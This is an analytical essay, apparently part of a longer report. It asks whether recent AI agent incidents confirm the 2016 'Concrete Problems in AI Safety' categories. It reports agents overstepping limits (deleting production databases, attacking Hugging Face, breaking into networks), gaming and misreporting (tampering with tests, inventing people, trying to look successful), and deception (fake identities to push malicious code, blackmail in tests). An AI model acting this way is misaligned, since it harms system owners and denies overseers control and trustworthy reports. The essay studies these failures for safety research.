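Untrusted instructions and components account for 103 of the 199 incidents. These are security problems, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not cover. Their share depends heavily on which incidents a researcher counts. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 88 involved an adversary, but 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm did not. The paper's list would therefore look nearly irrelevant in a sample of demonstrations and widely applicable in a sample of accidents.

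The remaining root causes don't fit the five problems neatly either. "Goal overreach" covers both tampering with tests, which resembles reward hacking, and leaving the assigned scope, which can be a side effect. "Unchecked authority" resembles a failure of oversight, but often not in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues found that asking a simulated user to confirm actions prevented all harm in the replications where they tried it, so overseeing individual actions was often practical.

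The experiments with warnings come closer to the 2016 distinctions than the labels do. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separates faults in the objective from faults in learning by whether the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect. A warning fills one important gap in an agent's beliefs, though it doesn't make them perfect. In 53 of the 208 harmful sessions, a warning halved the harm whether it came early or just before the step, which suggests that the agent was missing information. The 42 sessions in which agents persisted despite a warning look more like faults in the objective.

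Warning the agent about a consequence is only a rough substitute for the 2016 test. The warning also reminds the agent that somebody cares about the consequence, so it may change the agent's priorities as well as its beliefs. An agent that ignores the warning may have misunderstood it. Even if the agent clearly lacked information, that doesn't show that the situation differed from training, as distributional shift requires.

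### What the rebuilds could not test

Few reports name the exact model, so Wang and colleagues tested current models instead of trying to recover the originals. A replication that produces harm shows that the reported mistake can still happen. If current models avoid the mistake, the original model may still have made it, since some replications worked only with older or weaker models. The five models in the main runs did not include either of the models behind Replit's agent.

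Reports also tend to leave out the conversation and tool outputs that led to the harmful action. Twelve replications produced no harm with any model, and seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations. The seven included cloud versions of the Kiro outage and of a deletion with Terraform, the tool involved in the DataTalks.Club loss. The reports gave the destructive command but little of what came before it, so the people who built the replications had to guess the rest. The fact that they couldn't reproduce the Kiro outage is therefore not evidence for Amazon's account of it.

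Two builders can also turn the same report into different experiments. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions, and both sets then ran with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 sessions in the new set and 11 of 33 in the original. But the two sets gave the same result on whether the incident recurred for only six of the 11 incidents. The average across many incidents therefore seems more reliable than the result for any one of them, including Replit's. In seven other replications that produced harm, the matched control differed from the incident condition in more than the hazard, so part of the measured effect may come from those other differences.

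The most important limit for the 2016 categories is that ROGUE-AI doesn't examine training. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents that they could reproduce only by training a model. They ran finished models, so they could change what an agent saw in a session but not the rewards or data used to train it. A strict finding of reward hacking, or of poor oversight during training, would need a second model trained without the suspected fault as a matched control. Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 came close to this, but it required access to the model's training, which outside researchers rarely have for a commercial agent.

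## Whether a fitting category confirms a prediction

Some analysts treat agent failures that fit the five headings of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) as evidence that its warnings were right. Whether this is justified depends partly on the paper's predictions, which were fairly modest.

Amodei and colleagues expected the five problems to become "increasingly important" as AI grew more capable and took on more important functions. They named three trends that could make the problems worse. Reinforcement learning, which ties a system closely to its environment, was becoming more promising. Agents and environments were becoming more complex, so an agent has more to disturb and may be sophisticated enough to hack its reward dangerously. Systems were also gaining autonomy. They argued that software that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, while a system that controls an industrial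 process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct.

All three trends have continued, and some commentators connect them to recent incidents. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* traces the attack on Hugging Face to a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks only a model's final answer. Training then reinforces every step that led to a correct answer, so a model that cheated gets as much reinforcement as one that solved the problem.

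The forecast got the direction right, and it could have been wrong. The five problems might have faded if developers had limited AI to answering questions, or if someone had solved reward hacking early. But the paper gave no incident rates, dates or ranking of the problems, so it would have been consistent with a decade in which reward hacking caused most accidents or hardly any. A rising number of incidents is also a poor test, because the number would rise as more people used agents, whatever was causing the failures.

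### Claims that the warnings came true

Most of the recent claims that a prediction has been confirmed concern general warnings about misaligned AI, and the 2016 list is only a part of those warnings. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, who thinks misalignment has quickly gone from a hypothesis to something seen in the laboratory and is starting to appear in the real world. The article contrasts his view with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who six years earlier had dismissed such fears as relevant only "in a fantasy world".

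Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in the online appendix to their 2025 book, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including cheating on coding tasks, blackmail in a test and extreme flattery of users. They write that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts. According to this theory, training gives AI systems motives very different from human ones.

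*How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026), prompted by the Hugging Face attack, used Claude to look for both false and accurate predictions in documents from before 2015. Claude's main conclusion was that Yudkowsky had been both the most wrong and the most prescient. This approach is more careful than collecting only accurate predictions, but Claude already knew how events had turned out when it interpreted vague passages.

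The best argument for counting recent failures as confirmation rests on comparing the warnings with what other experts expected. If one group expected capable agents to deceive people and get around restrictions, and another thought this would happen only in fantasy, the incidents are evidence for the first group's view. They don't help to decide whether such behaviour will end in catastrophe or developers will manage it. Similarly, an agent deleting a database is evidence against the view that agents would never do that, but not against the view that loose permissions are to blame.

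### Anecdotes and unfalsifiable theories

The critics have two main complaints, about the quality of the evidence and about theories that no evidence could contradict.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Lessons from a Chimp* in 2025. The paper compares the evidence for AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

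Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in AI research. In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. A study of models cheating at chess defined "hacks" to include unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Many experiments also give a model two conflicting instructions and a sinister cover story. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model wavering over whether to shut down shows much the same thing as one wavering between two desserts, although it sounds more alarming.

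An anecdote can establish that a behaviour is possible, but not that the system tends towards it. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. An observer has to see whether it happens again to know whether the player cheats or made one mistake. This is their answer to the argument that one bad case is enough when the worst outcome is terrible.

Later research has answered some of these objections. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt incidents with matched controls, and Anthropic replayed its transcripts many times. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute itself reported that an agent had invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the institute had never seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world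 "without specific prompting". This case answers the complaint that researchers scripted the bad behaviour, but a single case doesn't show how often such behaviour happens.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the second complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and their essay replies to critics of that aim.) They object that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support for their theory but dismiss good behaviour as weak evidence, because developers train models to seem friendly. The same reasoning would dismiss a colleague's bringing cookies to the office as weak evidence of generosity, since a poisoner might bring them too, yet generosity is the better explanation unless there is specific evidence of a plot.

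This is a fair criticism of a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence, because such a theory cannot gain much support from the failures of current models. But the alternative Barnett and colleagues propose has the same weakness. They argue that all six behaviours on the list are recognisably human, so a "human drives" theory fits them better. Humans flatter, cheat and blackmail, but they also tell the truth and help strangers, so nearly anything a model trained on human writing might do would fit this theory.

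Their criticism also does not apply to much of the 2016 list. They regard reward hacking as a real problem in existing systems, and think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents of this kind. They reject the inference from such failures to near-certain extinction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not make that inference, and says in its introduction that one need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively.

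Word choice can also make an incident seem to support more than it does. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* says commentators first described such behaviour as agents finding ways around safeguards, then began to cite it as evidence that advanced AI may be hard to control.

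### Popper and the case Adler had not seen

The philosopher Karl Popper worried about theories that fit cases too easily. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls working in Vienna in 1919 with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler analysed it without difficulty, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it "thousand-and-one-fold".

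Popper meant that the earlier cases may have been no better than this one. Each showed only that Adler could interpret a case in the light of his theory, yet Adler counted it as further support. To show how weak this support was, Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

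The 2016 headings, read loosely, can also fit opposite decisions. Suppose one agent breaks a code freeze to repair a failing website and damages the database, while another obeys the freeze and lets the website go down. Someone classifying the incidents could call the first a side effect, because the agent ignored the database, and the second distributional shift, because the agent followed a rule meant for ordinary conditions during an emergency. If both decisions fit the list, the fit is weak evidence of why either agent acted as it did.

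Popper contrasted Adler with Einstein, whose theory of gravity implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. Finding no displacement in 1919 would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it results from a "risky" prediction, one that people who did not accept the theory would have expected to fail. He also warned that anyone who looks for confirmations of a theory can easily find them for nearly any theory. Raji and Dobbe looked for cases that fitted the headings they had chosen, so their search was very unlikely to fail.

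The strict definitions are less like Adler's theory, because they rule some incidents out. The definition of safe exploration, for example, excluded Mythos 5's upload. The strict definitions are usually hard to apply because evidence is missing, which is why every category was "not shown" for Replit. Popper also thought a theory nobody could refute could still have value. He thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology.

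### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers who discuss this problem distinguish prediction from accommodation. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but many philosophers still call his explanation a prediction because he apparently did not use the oddity to build his theory.

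On this definition, nobody designed the 2016 headings to accommodate Replit's deleted database, and the accommodation happens later, when a coder decides how to apply a heading. The coder has to decide whether the prompt counts as the objective, and whether the database an agent is working on counts as part of the environment it was supposed to leave alone. A coder who makes these decisions after reading about the incident can choose the answers that make a heading fit.

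Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a hypothesis came before the evidence. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good mainly for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger. A more common view today is that prediction matters indirectly, as a sign of something else that makes a theory credible.

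Patrick Maher's coin-flip example illustrates this view. One person writes down the results of 99 flips as they happen, then guesses that the next will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 flips in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two lists are identical, but most people would trust the second person's guess about the last flip more. Getting 99 flips right by luck is very unlikely, so that person probably has a reliable method.

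Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theory overfits if it follows the accidents of a particular set of data so closely that it does worse on new data. In their example, a scientist named Penny Predictor bases her theory on part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while another, Annie Accommodator, sees all of the same data before proposing hers. Penny's accurate predictions are evidence that she did not overfit, but Annie may have.

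Their argument draws on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data:

estimated accuracy = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter lets the model fit the existing data more closely, so the formula subtracts a penalty for it. If a reader can calculate this score for both theories, knowing who predicted what adds nothing. That history matters when the reader cannot see how much freedom each scientist had to adjust the theory to fit the data.

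A coder's unstated choices about how to apply the headings work rather like adjustable parameters in an equation, so a perfect fit might reflect only the coder's flexibility. If the coder publishes the rules before reading any incidents, readers can judge how much freedom those rules allow.

Fitting a hypothesis to known data is not always a mistake. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' scores. The average is bound to fit the scores because it was calculated from them, but it is still correct. Mayo asks whether a claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The average passes, since a wrong average would not fit the scores. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as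 nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A coder who tries five loosely defined categories on each incident and reports whichever fits has much the same problem.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has its own advantage. Scientists who collected their data before anyone proposed a hypothesis cannot have manipulated the data to support it. Similarly, an engineer who has never heard of the 2016 list has no reason to make an incident report fit its headings, while a researcher who expects reward hacking might design an experiment that encourages it. The greater risk with incident reports is in how coders interpret them.

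### What one fitting incident is worth

The more loosely the five headings are read, the weaker the evidence a fit provides. As an invented example, suppose each heading, read loosely, fits 40% of agent failures, independently of the others. The probability that none fits is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so at least one fits about 92% of failures. If each fits only 10%, at least one fits about 41%.

Real headings overlap, so they are not independent. If the same incidents tend to fit several headings, the chance that at least one fits is below 92%. If all five always fit the same incidents, that chance would be 40%, and a coder who had applied one heading would learn nothing from the other four.

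A high rate of fitting would still be good evidence if failures with other causes rarely fitted. Bayes' theorem makes the comparison explicit:

new odds = old odds × Pr(evidence | theory true) / Pr(evidence | theory false)

Suppose the theory is that faults in objectives, oversight or learning cause most agent accidents, and the alternative is that most come from ordinary mistakes in running computer systems. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that a coder finds a heading that fits an incident with probability 0.98 if the theory is true and 0.95 if it is false. One fitting incident then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to 50.8%.

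Suppose the theory gives a specific result a probability of 0.6 and the alternative gives it only 0.1. Observing that result raises the odds sixfold and moves the same person from 50% to about 86%. It would take 58 of the loosely fitting incidents to have the same effect, even if each were independent evidence. In practice they would not be, because a coder who reads a heading generously once will probably do so every time.

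An incident that fitted no heading would be more informative. Its probability would be 0.02 if the theory were true and 0.05 if it were false, so it would multiply the odds that the theory is true by 0.4. But such incidents would be rare either way, so a long run of good fits should not reassure anyone much.

These results depend most on the probability of a fit when the theory is false, which researchers could measure. They could take reports of outages caused by human engineers, mix them with reports of agent incidents, and rewrite them all to hide who or what was acting. If coders found side effects and distributional shift nearly as often in the human cases, the headings would describe features that accidents share whether or not AI is involved.

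### Sorting the same incidents by ordinary faults

Another test of the 2016 headings is whether a rival list fits the incidents equally well. The table sorts six incidents under five ordinary operations faults, read as loosely as the 2016 headings. Excess permissions means the agent had more access than its task required. Wrong environment means it acted on a live system instead of a test system, or relied on outdated information about a system. Absence of change control means nobody had to approve or check a risky step. Shared backups are backups that the same action could destroy along with the original data, and poor logging includes logs that nobody read in time.

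| Incident | Excess permissions | Wrong environment | No change control | Shared backups | Poor logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Amazon's Kiro outage | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5's break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
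| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Every incident fits at least one of the faults. The 2016 list fits five of the six incidents, and it also fits the sixth, the Kiro outage, if the employees' account is right. A good fit is therefore little reason to prefer the 2016 list.

Fitting the incidents gives little reason to prefer the operations list either. "Excess permissions" fits all six partly because any agent that did damage must have had some way to do it, which makes the category about as easy to apply as distributional shift. The operations list also benefits from hindsight. Its faults are familiar, but anyone choosing five today would know about PocketOS and would naturally include shared backups. The 2016 headings existed before all six incidents, so a fairer comparison would fix the rules for both lists now and apply them to incidents from next year.

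The two lists differ more in what they leave unexplained. No operations fault explains why Replit's agent invented people, or why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after writing that it was out of scope. None of the 2016 headings covers how Railway stored PocketOS's backups. Incidents like these are more useful for comparing the lists than another database deletion that fits both.

### When both descriptions are true

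A supporter of the 2016 list can reply that the two lists are compatible, because excess permissions help explain how an agent was able to delete a database, while a badly specified objective might explain why it tried. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, both the shared database and the choice of model affected the outcome.

Transformer draws a similar conclusion from the security tests of 2026. Developers and evaluators need better testing practices, including better monitoring and ways to shut models down. But those practices won't be enough, because models have internet access in ordinary use and some customers can use versions with fewer safeguards. The models also did things their developers and operators didn't want, whether they had escaped or someone had given them access by mistake.

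Broad categories can be useful for prevention even if they predict little. An engineer who asks what an agent might damage on the way to its goal may notice an unprotected database, and one who asks how the agent could appear to succeed without succeeding may add an independent test. Overlap between categories does little harm here and might even help, because an engineer who misses a danger under one category may catch it under another.

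The list is worth keeping as a checklist if it helps people prevent accidents, and researchers could test that by giving it to some teams and not others. But even if the teams with the checklist had fewer accidents, that wouldn't show that the 2016 paper correctly identified what causes present-day agents to fail.

A narrower hypothesis would be easier to test. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that agents have a fairly general tendency to try to look as though they have performed well, possibly at the expense of other goals. It suggests that this tendency may also be why agents sometimes delete files or use credentials they shouldn't. If so, agents should misbehave most where it is easiest to appear successful without succeeding.

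Replit's agent is an awkward case for this hypothesis because it exaggerated the damage it had done. A dramatic confession may also please an angry user, but if appearing to succeed and confessing to disaster both count as seeking approval, the hypothesis can explain opposite behaviors, as Adler's theory could. To avoid this, its supporters would need to say in advance when they expect each behavior.

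### A risky prediction for each problem

A prediction from the 2016 list is risky in Popper's sense only if someone who had just the operations list would not expect the predicted result. The examples below are possible experiments with illustrative thresholds.

Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn to avoid negative side effects in general, because different tasks involve similar kinds of damage. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model with a penalty for unrequested changes to files and another without it, then give both the same permissions in an unfamiliar cloud account. The developer might predict that the penalty would at least halve unrequested deletions there. Equal deletion rates would count against the idea. Predicting only that agents do more damage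 in complex environments would carry little risk of being wrong, since careless people do too.

A similar experiment could test reward hacking. One copy of a model would train with a grader that has a known loophole, and the other with the loophole closed. Both would then do new tasks in which cheating earns nothing. If reward hacking in training explains why deployed agents disable tests or invent results, the first copy should do these things much more often, perhaps at least twice as often. Equal rates would suggest another cause, such as habits the model picked up from human-written code.

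The oversight problem implies that agents should behave worst where their work takes longest to check. Researchers could test this with mistakes that are equally easy for an agent to avoid, some of which take a grader a minute to find and others an hour. The mistakes that take an hour to find should be several times more common, and the gap should shrink in a copy of the model whose graders inspected everything during training. If the gap stayed the same, evaluation time would be a poor explanation for it. The test would also distinguish the 2016 paper's oversight problem from oversight in the everyday sense, because nobody supervises either copy during the test.

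Outsiders could test the safe exploration category without access to training. If agents run dangerous commands to find out what the commands do, they would be expected to mostly stop when they can get the same information safely. A dry run, for instance, reports what a command would change without changing anything. An agent that already knows what the command does and runs it anyway is not exploring. The information would have to be neutral, because a warning might stop an agent for other reasons.

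Predicting failures from distributional shift requires the most information from the developer. Before the test, the developer would list situations that were rare in training, such as very long sessions or live customer data, and predict that, among equally difficult tasks, the agent will make more errors in rarer situations. The developer should also predict that the agent's stated confidence will hardly fall, because the 2016 paper's main concern was confident errors. Before its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic could have predicted from its simulated training environments that its models would sometimes mistake a real network for a simulated one, but it published that explanation only after the break-ins.
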